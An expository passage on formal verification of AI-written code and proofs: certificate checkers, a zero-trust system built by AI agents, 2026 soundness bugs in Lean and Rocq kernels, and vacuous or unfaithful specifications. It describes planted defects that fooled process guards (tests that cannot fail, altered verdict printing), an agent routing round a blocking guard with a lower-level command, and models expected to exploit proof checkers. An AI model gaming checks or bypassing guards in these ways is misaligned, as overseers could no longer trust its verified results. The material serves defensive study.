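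Testing with spliced records found 13 bugs in four sets of tools, and seven of them affected soundness. One tool checked a point's coordinates but not whether the flag attached to the point agreed with them. An earlier method that tested only valid runs found none of these soundness bugs in the same amount of time. Philipp's tests of LRAT checkers also include about 3,200 cases that a checker must reject, such as proofs with damaged hints.

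### Two checkers and a list of what is trusted

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes an attempt to use certificates throughout a verification system. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of the system's code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or proofs. Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or game the checker, and that any solver may be wrong.

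The system accepts certificates from SAT solvers, from a modified version of z3, and from clingo, a logic-program solver that contains clasp. When z3 cannot justify a step, it must mark the gap as a *hole*, a step that always fails its check. The checker works backwards from the final contradiction. Every step on which the contradiction depends must pass, and every assumption must come from the original query. Holes elsewhere in the file do not affect the verdict.

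Most certificate formats have two checkers. Agents first write a specification, a checker and a soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. Other agents then write a faster checker in Rust and use Verus to prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. The two checkers depend on different kernels, solvers and compilers, so a bug in one of those tools is unlikely to affect both checkers. The part that handles bit-strings and floating-point numbers has only one checker.

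The system freezes a specification once reviewers have approved it. An agent may report, with evidence, that the specification is unworkable, but may not change it. Otherwise the easiest way to finish a hard proof would be to weaken the statement being proved.

Each product also comes with a *trust manifest*, a written list of everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold. In outline, it sorts the parts like this:

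| Still trusted | No longer trusted |
|---|---|
| Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers | z3, for certified queries |
| Verus's front end and standard library | clasp and the SAT solver CaDiCaL |
| Some of the code that reads input files | Verus's last translation step, which a validator checks for each query |
| The specifications and their copies for Verus | The certificates |
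| The code that prints verdicts | The agents' code, tests and reports |
| The tools that protect specifications and check the manifest | |

The specifications and their copies come to about 5,000 lines, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. Even without the rest of the system, a builder can use such a list to show readers exactly what a claim of "verified" leaves unchecked.

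The checkers certified all 3,726 SMT queries that Verus generated for 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers certified 3,710 of them, and the separate chain for bit-strings certified the other 16. Three of the packages were the Verus-verified checkers themselves, whose correctness would otherwise have depended on z3. For logic programs, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from clingo. Another 31 runs produced no valid proof, and in 322 runs clingo did not write one because the proof format did not support the chosen options.

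The perfect score for Verus queries doesn't show how well the system would do on other people's code. The other 17 packages were small examples, and agents had written eight of them to explore Verus's features before the format existed. Other people's code might produce queries about text strings, for instance, which the checkers don't support and report as not certified.

A certificate also covers only the query that the solver received, so checking it cannot reveal the known errors in Verus's front end. A solver can supply a valid proof of the wrong statement (see "Checking that the proved statement is the intended one").

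### Planting defects in the system

To test the safeguards, Philipp first told AI agents to deceive the system, but the models' own safety training made them refuse or stop. He then used a fixed catalogue of planted defects, each designed to get a false claim or a worthless test accepted:

| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False LRAT proof | 5 | 0 | no repair needed |
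| Error in the last translation step | 39 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden command that skips a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered printing of the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The LRAT checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them. The ordinary code that enforced the process rules let through 14 of 17 because of six gaps.

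Three of the gaps were in guards that covered too little. The protection of frozen specifications blocked only some ways of changing a file. The tool that looked for forbidden commands skipped some file types and missed commands that ran over more than one line.

The other three cases had no guard. Nothing checked whether a test could fail. The translation validator ran only because the agents had instructions to run it. The manifest named the functions that print the verdict but did not prevent changes to their contents, so an agent was able to alter the printed result.

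The repaired system stopped every defect in the catalogue, but the repairs targeted those same defects. After a first repair to the printing functions, an outside reviewer found two new variants that still passed. The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

One agent was cleaning up after a test when a guard blocked it from deleting something. With no bad intentions, it tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. Philipp concludes that the guards should run outside the agents' reach and block the effect of an action, whichever command produces it.

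The reviews have a similar weakness because all the agents use models from one family, so the agent that reviews a specification may miss a mistake for the same reason that the agent that wrote it did. Two checkers with different kernels help catch errors in proofs, but not a misunderstanding that both specifications share.

### What a certificate costs

Asking a solver for proofs can make it slower or force it to switch off some of its techniques, so it solves fewer queries in the time available. Shah and colleagues measured this on queries from Verus, Dafny and F*, another language built for verification. The table gives the percentage of queries solved within 60 seconds:

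| Source of queries | z3 without proofs | z3 with proofs | cvc5 with proofs | Sundance with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Dafny | 98.0 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| F* | 97.8 | 97.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

Requiring proofs stops z3 from solving nearly a third of the Dafny queries, but almost none of the F* queries. The comparison between solvers favours z3 because all the queries come from projects that developers had already verified with it. The comparison also excludes queries that use features Sundance does not support, and these made up between 3 and 9 per cent of each set.

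Sundance writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, which adds very little time. Shah and colleagues checked all of these proofs, and all passed except one, whose check timed out. Sundance has about 13,600 lines of code, compared with 519,000 for z3. However, Shah and colleagues note that program verifiers do not check solvers' proofs in practice.

Checking certificates takes extra time, and the amount varies widely. In Philipp's system, certifying the 3,726 queries and validating their translation took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages, but for one package checking took seven times as long as verification. In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, checking certificates took a median of 13 times as long as producing them with one method, and about the same time with the other. On large SAT proofs, though, Philipp's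 verified LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread.

A system that samples many candidates can avoid most of this overhead by searching with the fast solver and no proofs. It then requests a certificate only for a candidate that the solver has accepted and the system intends to keep. If the certificate fails or takes too long, the verdict on that candidate is Unknown, and the search can continue.

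## Relying on the kernel of a proof assistant

A certificate lets users trust a small checker instead of a large solver, and proof assistants have worked the same way for about half a century. Most of the code in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle helps users find proofs. Errors in that code should be harmless, because only the small *kernel* determines whether a proof is accepted. Until 2026, few people tried hard to get a false proof past a kernel. That year, AI systems found errors in the kernels of both Rocq and Lean, and AI-written proofs grew too long for anyone to read.

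### How a kernel confines trust

In Lean and Rocq, a finished proof is an object that people can store and check again. This short Lean proof shows that if A and B are both true, then so are B and A:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here `h`, a proof of "A and B", is a pair whose first part, `h.1`, proves A and whose second part, `h.2`, proves B. The *proof term* after `:=` swaps the two parts. The kernel computes what the new pair proves and compares it with the claim. It would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, because that pair begins with a proof of A where the claim needs a proof of B.

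People rarely write such terms by hand. They write commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean's front end, the *elaborator*, turns these into a term. They can also write *metaprograms*, which run inside Lean and build terms directly. A language model may write any of this, but the kernel checks only the finished term. A mistake outside the kernel should therefore at worst make the kernel reject the term, which amounts to Unknown.

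Isabelle follows a design by Robin Milner. Its kernel defines a data type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions can create a value of that type. One of these functions takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Isabelle's programming language, ML, rejects any code that tries to create a theorem any other way, so Isabelle does not need to keep the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this design also allows a smaller kernel. He points out that the kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in support for complicated data types and recursive functions, while Isabelle constructs these outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it cannot introduce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and rates two related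 systems with smaller kernels, HOL Light and HOL4, as safer.

### Why one proof of False is enough

Lean has a proposition named `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone who did have one could use it to prove any statement:

```
theorem anything (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

This theorem is legitimate because it only describes what would follow from `h`. The same rule holds in ordinary logic. Suppose P and "not P" are both true. Then "P or Q" is true for any Q, because P is true. But "not P" rules out P, so Q must be true.

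If a kernel accepts a proof of `False`, one more line proves any theorem, and another proves its negation. Any other false theorem is just as harmful. For example, a proof of 1 = 2 combines with the ordinary proof that 1 ≠ 2 to give `False`. People who find a kernel error usually reduce it to a short proof of `False`, which is the clearest evidence of the error.

Such an error affects only the theorems whose proofs used it, and running the repaired kernel on the old proofs will identify those proofs.

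### Errors in the logic, the kernel and the surrounding tools

Sometimes the rules themselves are contradictory, and then even a perfect kernel will accept a proof of `False`. Isabelle once had such an error, which Kunčar and Popescu described in 2015. Its rules allowed these two definitions together:

- T is a type whose values are "true" and c.
- c is the statement that T has more than one value.

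If c is true, then T has only one value, so c is false. If c is false, T has two values, so c is true. Either definition could be harmless alone, but Isabelle did not detect that they were circular together. Its developers have since changed the rules.

There is good evidence that Lean's logic is free of such errors. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if a standard set theory is. That theory consists of the usual axioms, known as ZFC, and the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that Lean's logic and this set theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

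More often, the rules are fine but the kernel's code leaves out a check they require. Most of the Lean errors described below are of this kind.

The software the kernel runs on can also contain errors. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, this count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel might then continue using memory it had already released, and an attacker could exploit this to prove `False`. The same release replaced old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because they gave wrong results in rare cases.

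Finally, the tools around a kernel can misreport what it has checked. In Lean and Isabelle, the command `sorry` marks a gap in a proof, and a final build is supposed to reject it. Makarius (2026) explains in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that a confusion of options made the December 2025 release of Isabelle accept `sorry` in such builds. A script that relied on the build could have counted an unfinished proof as complete. The developers replaced the release in January.

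Isabelle's users were discussing the wider problem long before AI systems could search for kernel errors. In a mailing-list discussion with Makarius, Tjark Weber wrote that proof assistants had developed among people who usually act in good faith, and warned that an Isabelle file is therefore not in itself a machine-checked proof. In another discussion, with Schmalz, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models and wrong axioms.

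### The errors of 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, with hints from experts. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but newer models soon found errors there.

The first was issue 14484, which Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It concerned *free variables*, placeholders that usually stand for a temporary assumption. If one remains in a finished definition, the assumption is still in use outside the argument that allowed it. Lean's kernel rejected free variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but did not check for them in "opaque" definitions, whose contents are hidden from later proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* adds that an attacker could exploit the error only from a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways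 to make Lean accept a bad proof.

The next error was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof relied on a kernel error, now known as issue 14576.

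The error was in how the kernel handled *nested* data types. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so the type "tree" appears inside the type "list". To process this definition, the kernel creates an auxiliary type for lists of trees. The definition could also put the trees in a box instead of a list, and the box type could take an extra parameter that it never uses. The kernel dropped this parameter when it created the auxiliary type, so it never checked it. An attacker could put an expression there that Lean's rules forbid and use it to prove `False`.

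Nobody could do this in ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator checks the parameter, but a metaprogram can bypass the elaborator and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprograms. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, rejects this idea in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), arguing that an attacker could still write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

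Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a small proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later and published a new release the same day. In August, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, added the error to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more errors with AI models. Two of the errors fixed in August each involved a test that was sometimes inconclusive.

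One error involved the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. For example, "some number is greater than 0" can be proved using the number 1 or the number 2. If Lean let users extract the number from a proof, the equality of the two proofs would give 1 = 2. The kernel has a guard against this, which applies only to propositions. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition and skipped the guard, which made the whole system unsound. The repaired kernel rejects such input.

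The other error concerned a test for whether two expressions are equal. The test can miss an equality, but it never reports a false one. It can therefore return "yes" for a and b, "yes" for b and c, but "no" for a and c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After the first two tests, a, b and c were in one group, so the result for a and c changed to "yes". An OpenAI agent used such changing results to build a definition whose type did not match its behaviour, and from that it proved `False` in two ways.

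*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an error outside the kernel. The error involves a function that extracts part of a text. For a part at an extremely distant position, Lean's mathematical definition of the function returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. The command `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. By combining both results, the team proved that an empty text was not empty, and then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

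The kernel checked this proof correctly, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks, but the proof relied on a false axiom added by `native_decide`. The axiom appeared in the output of `#print axioms`, which lists everything a proof assumes.

### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, whatever their origin, and recommends checking them with a program named Comparator. The procedure has four steps:

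1. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge file* with the theorem's statement, a `sorry` in place of its proof, and a list of permitted axioms.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and blocks the network.
3. It exports the result as plain text.
4. A separate process reads the text, compares the statement and axioms with the challenge, and runs the kernel on the proof.

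The export matters because compiled Lean files can contain malformed data, and merely loading them can corrupt the kernel's memory. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used a malformed number that Lean's arithmetic code misread, which made two contradictory comparisons both seem true. `#print axioms` listed only one standard axiom, and two checkers that loaded compiled files accepted the proof. Comparator rejected it because writing the number out as text and reading it back in turned it into an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked.

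The summer's kernel errors give a rough measure of how much this separation helps. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists six fixes for known or possible soundness errors and states which of the errors affected Comparator's users. Four did not affect them. The other two, including the Collatz error, remain after the export because they are errors in how the kernel checks the proof itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that an attacker could exploit the Collatz error even through Comparator, so catching such an error requires a different kernel.

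### How independent the kernels are

Because Lean stores proofs as objects, a second kernel can check them without using any of the first one's code. The main alternative kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another is Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, whose code closely follows the official kernel's.

The Collatz proof passed both the official kernel and an older version of nanoda, through a different error in each. Nanoda checked the parameter that the official kernel ignored, but it did not check whether an expression that extracts part of a data structure names the right type of structure. The proof put an expression of this kind in that parameter, so neither program rejected it.

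So two kernels can have unrelated errors and still accept the same false proof. This would be very unlikely if false proofs arose at random, but an attacker who knows both errors can combine them on purpose. The error in nanoda had been public for about a week, and nanoda's author had already fixed it, when someone reported the one in Lean. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's error. A builder who relies on a second kernel therefore needs its latest version.

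Lean4Lean had the Collatz error too, for a simpler reason: Carneiro had copied the official kernel's method for such data types. In other cases, the pattern was different:

| Error in the official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter of a nested type | Checked the parameter, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof through its own error | Had the same error |
| "Cannot tell" treated as "not a proposition" | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
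| Equality answers that changed | Rejected both false proofs | No published result |
| Overflow of the reference count | Not affected | Runs on the same underlying software |

The second row shows that even a separately written program can share a mistake. Nanoda would not have caught that error, and Lean4Lean would not have caught the first. Each catches some errors that the other misses, so using both is safer than using one.

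Paulson is sceptical about this approach. Storing proofs uses a lot of memory, and he wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further errors that Selsam's first search had found. This shows that a second kernel would have stopped those particular attacks, but they were test cases that researchers had made for the purpose, so they do not quite answer Paulson, who was asking about real use.

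### Kernels that come with a proof

Testing several kernels reduces the chance of a shared error but cannot exclude one. A *verified* kernel comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) reports the start of such a project. Carneiro wrote the kernel in Lean so that he could prove facts about it in Lean, and this work uncovered a soundness bug early on. At the time of the Collatz proof, the verification did not yet cover the data types involved. De Moura expects that completing this part would have exposed the error.

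The first Lean kernel with a finished proof was con-leche. Claude models wrote the program and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each proof of a proposition corresponds to a member of that proposition's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

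The guarantee still depends on the proof's assumption that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel also checked the proof, which is somewhat circular, but an error in that kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to depend on it, and other kernels can check the same proof. A compiler error could also make the running program differ from the one in the proof.

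To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. A proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Like Philipp's paired certificate checkers, the two programs use different compilers and supporting software, but their checking methods are not independent.

The verified kernel Con-leche is fast enough to check Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library of about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and it executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

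A verified kernel already existed in Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Kumar, who published the Collatz proof, co-wrote Candle. Candle's correctness proof extends to the machine code and covers more of the system than con-leche's does, but Candle cannot check Lean proofs, and most of the large AI-written proofs are in Lean.

Breitner also applied something like Paulson's advice to Lean. His tool lean-inductive-models rebuilds complicated data types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the rebuilt types behave as they should. It detects both false proofs based on the changing equality answers. He describes this work in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), where he also counts 36 kernels in a public collection for testing Lean checkers.

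### The bet on a flawed proof

In September 2026, two specialists made a public bet of 256 dollars, payable to charity, on whether a false AI-written proof would fool Lean's experts within a year. The one betting that it will happen has worked in formal verification and computer security for about eight years, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib.

The proof has to claim an important result and pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to find the flaw. The flaw may be an error in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

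The two agree that people will find more errors in Lean and that AI models will try to cheat. They disagree about how long a false proof can stay hidden.

The security specialist expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean proofs, because these are easy to check automatically. Such training often produces models that exploit the checker, and they are quickly getting better at it. Attacks on computers have also used effects that almost nobody had considered, such as changing one part of a memory chip by repeatedly reading the part next to it. With enough training, a model might learn to get invalid proofs past both Lean and the people who inspect its work.

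The Mathlib specialist replies that an attack has to leave traces. A metaprogram that interferes with Lean needs certain unusual commands, and reviewers can search for them. If the attack targets the kernel, the suspicious data must still be in the exported text, which experts can examine without running the attacker's code. To escape detection, a false proof would have to look normal under every kind of inspection. The Collatz proof did not, because the elaborator rejects its bad definition when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code.

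The main weakness of this argument is that a short attack, though easy to spot in a short file, is much harder to find in 100 million lines. The Mathlib specialist partly concedes this, and also admits to having paid little attention to mistakes in the trusted statement.

The Collatz case supports both sides, because the official kernel accepted the proof and Comparator would have too, but reviewers could tell that the proof was a cheat. There is also little evidence so far that models attack Lean unprompted. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean's errors without being asked.

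Since the bet began, con-leche has made a successful attack on the kernel much less likely, if people use it. It does not protect against a wrong statement, so exploiting one now looks like the more likely way for the security specialist to win.

### Checks for an AI-written proof

Lean's tools now make most of the necessary checks fairly easy:

1. Compile the proof in a sandbox, since AI-written Lean code can run other programs or delete files while it compiles.
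2. Take the statement from a trusted source, and read all the definitions it uses.
3. Run Comparator with only Lean's three standard axioms allowed. This excludes `sorry` and `native_decide`.
4. Run `lake check --paranoid`, a command that Lean introduced in October. It checks the proof with the official kernel, a version of that kernel with extra protection against memory errors, nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron.
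5. Keep the exported proof and, as with solvers, the version number of every checker.

The tools should be up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* lists nine stable releases between mid-July and mid-November, and several of them fixed soundness bugs. If the kernels disagree, the verdict should be Unknown until someone finds out why.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a deliberately misleading version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. All six kernel checks accepted the proof because it was valid for the statement as written.

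In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib before AI proved the hypothesis. When Levent Alpöge published the AI-written Lean proof in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche, which Breitner had created a few months earlier in response to that summer's kernel errors.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was harder to check because it was about 13 million lines long. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician who writes the blog Xena says that Anthropic asked him to examine the code, but his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He declined to confirm anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

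Other projects are even larger, and one has passed 50 million lines. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to outside kernels does not scale to this size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Until these are ready, the hardest proofs to check with a second kernel are the longest AI-written ones, which are also the ones people are least able to read.

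Checks have also been patchy for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena sees no reason to expect failures among the rest of the Lean proofs, but notes that for many of them nobody has yet systematically compared the statement with the paper, compiled the code and run the other tests.

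## Checking that the proved statement is the intended one

A verdict of True from a sound checker means that the program meets its specification if the stated assumptions hold and the environment (the compiler, the operating system, the network) behaves as the proof supposes. The checker can't determine whether the specification, the assumptions or the proof's model of the environment is right. Miranda (2026) therefore proposes in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question. Checking the question is harder now that language models often write the specification as well as the program.

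### Specifications that require too little

A Dafny method usually has a *precondition*, marked `requires`, which the caller must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, marked `ensures`, which the method guarantees in return. Someone who wants a sorting routine might write:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
    b := [];
}
```

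The postcondition requires the result to be in order. An empty list has no elements out of order, so Dafny is right to accept this routine, which throws its input away. Further requirements rule out the empty list but still allow other wrong results. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct result is [1, 3, 3]:

| What the specification requires | A wrong result it allows |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | [] |
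| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every value in it also occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every value in the input also occurs in it | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is in order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

The last line fully describes the result but not the program's other behaviour. Philipp gives an example from his own system, where the LRAT checker's specification requires only that the formula be unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts. A checker that rejected valid proofs on a secret signal, or copied its input to an extra output, would still meet that specification.

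Models often write conditions that exclude nothing. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least 0. Sometimes models write no condition at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs for translation into Python. On the HumanEval tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked little beyond whether the code was well formed and would terminate. The model probably left out postconditions because it was copying the examples in its prompt, which had none.

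Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition from the separate specification file. This is a rougher measure of quality, because a good postcondition may not need such a definition, and a postcondition using a definition that is always true would also count.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires that link for every component. Of its 1,545 fully verified Rust solutions to a set of programming-contest problems, 229 (15 per cent) failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. The other 1,316 passed, but only 535 also passed a set of checks that compare the preconditions and postconditions with the original task, so the specification was often inadequate even when the program seemed correct.

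### Specifications copied from a faulty program

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the programmer writes `if (total > 100)`. A model that reads this code may write the specification "orders above 100 euros get the discount". The program meets this specification, so the checker returns True, but a customer who spends exactly 100 euros doesn't get the discount they are owed.

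*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models each program and its task description, without revealing whether the program was correct. Each model wrote a specification for the program, and Frama-C checked the program against it. An incorrect program should fail this check if the specification is faithful.

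| Model | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs verified | Incorrect share of all verified programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

For two of the models, about half of the programs that received a True verdict were therefore incorrect. That share would be lower in a collection with fewer incorrect programs, and the models ran without their extended reasoning mode. The mistakes came from the specifications, not from Frama-C, which only checked each program against the specification it was given. More than half of the wrongly verified programs had a specification that repeated the program's error, and the rest had one that was too weak to expose it.

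Most incorrect programs failed verification, but often for the wrong reason, such as a malformed or mistaken specification. Only about a quarter of them received a specification that Wang and colleagues classified as faithful to the task.

A high verification rate can be a sign that the model copied its specification from the code. On the correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed more often when the model saw only the code (183 of 500) than when it also saw the task description (126). One task defined a growing diamond of cells step by step. When the model saw the description, it wrote a step-by-step specification that Frama-C could not prove. When it saw only the code, it repeated the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof was immediate.

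Repeated repair has the same weakness. A proof may fail because either the specification or the program is wrong, and a system that always revises the specification will tend to fit it to the program. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second model that could end the revisions while the proof was still failing. Across all three models, the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709, but for GPT-5.5 the number peaked after the first revision and then fell.

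### Assumptions that contradict each other

Dafny also accepts this method:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (rest: int)
    requires amount <= balance
    requires balance < amount
    ensures rest == balance - amount
{
    rest := 1000000;
}
```

No numbers satisfy both preconditions, so no call is permitted and the postcondition holds vacuously. The false invariant 5x + 3y = 299 led to a vacuous True in the same way. The contradiction will be exposed only if Dafny also verifies the code that calls `Withdraw`, because it will be unable to prove that the call meets both preconditions.

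Contradictions in mathematical statements are often harder to see. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found one in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. The formal statement described the smallest period N of a sequence by assuming that no number below N was a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so the assumption could never hold and the theorem was trivial.

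A simple test for contradictions is to have the checker try to prove `false` from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. A failed proof is an Unknown, so they may still be contradictory. An example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they are consistent, but it should be a typical one. For instance, only the empty list satisfies the assumption that every number in a list is both above and below 0.

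Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated such searches and ran them on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The tools reported 4,833 possible faults. They confirmed 398 of these with a machine-checked demonstration, for instance that the statement was false or its assumptions impossible. Most of the others were warnings, such as for a division with no visible check that the divisor isn't 0, and some turned out to be harmless. A fault that appears in several versions of a collection is counted several times.

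### Formal statements that mean something else

Even a consistent statement may differ from the one its author had in mind. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. The claim that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers is false there, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. The claim that a − b is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic but easy to prove in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of formal problem statements, also lists missing brackets, wrong quantifiers ("for every" in place of "there is") and dropped hypotheses among the common causes of such mistakes.

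Specialists make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 Annals papers. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements.

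In another seven cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption that the theorem needed. One theorem gave an upper bound containing the factor log ℓ, so the bound is 0 when ℓ is 1, but the quantity it bounds is positive. Most of these omissions were trivial, and a human reader would fill them in without noticing. A prover can't, so it might submit a correct disproof of the statement as written, even though nobody doubts the intended theorem.

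As of October 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to statements that did not match their sources, according to Browning and colleagues.

### A correct proof of a different problem

The statement can also change after someone has written it correctly. SMT solvers accept scripts in which `push` opens a temporary scope and `pop` closes it, withdrawing every assertion made inside. Philipp gave the solver Sundance a script equivalent to this one:

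```
(declare-const n Int)
(push 1)
(assert (= n 1))
(pop 1)             ; withdraws n = 1
(assert (= n 2))
(check-sat)
```

Only the last assertion is in force at the end, so n = 2 is a solution. Sundance ignored `push` and `pop`, kept both assertions and answered "unsatisfiable". It also produced a proof, which Philipp's formally verified LRAT checker accepted. The checker was right to accept it, because n cannot be both 1 and 2, but the proof was for a problem with both assertions in force, which is not the problem in the script.

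A verifier may check many functions in one solver session, with each function's assumptions in a separate scope. If all the assumptions stayed in force, one contradictory pair would make every later query "unsatisfiable", and the verifier would report every later function as correct. Philipp's SMT checkers avoid this by reading the original script themselves and accepting only assumptions that are still in force. Sundance's developers plan to fix the error.

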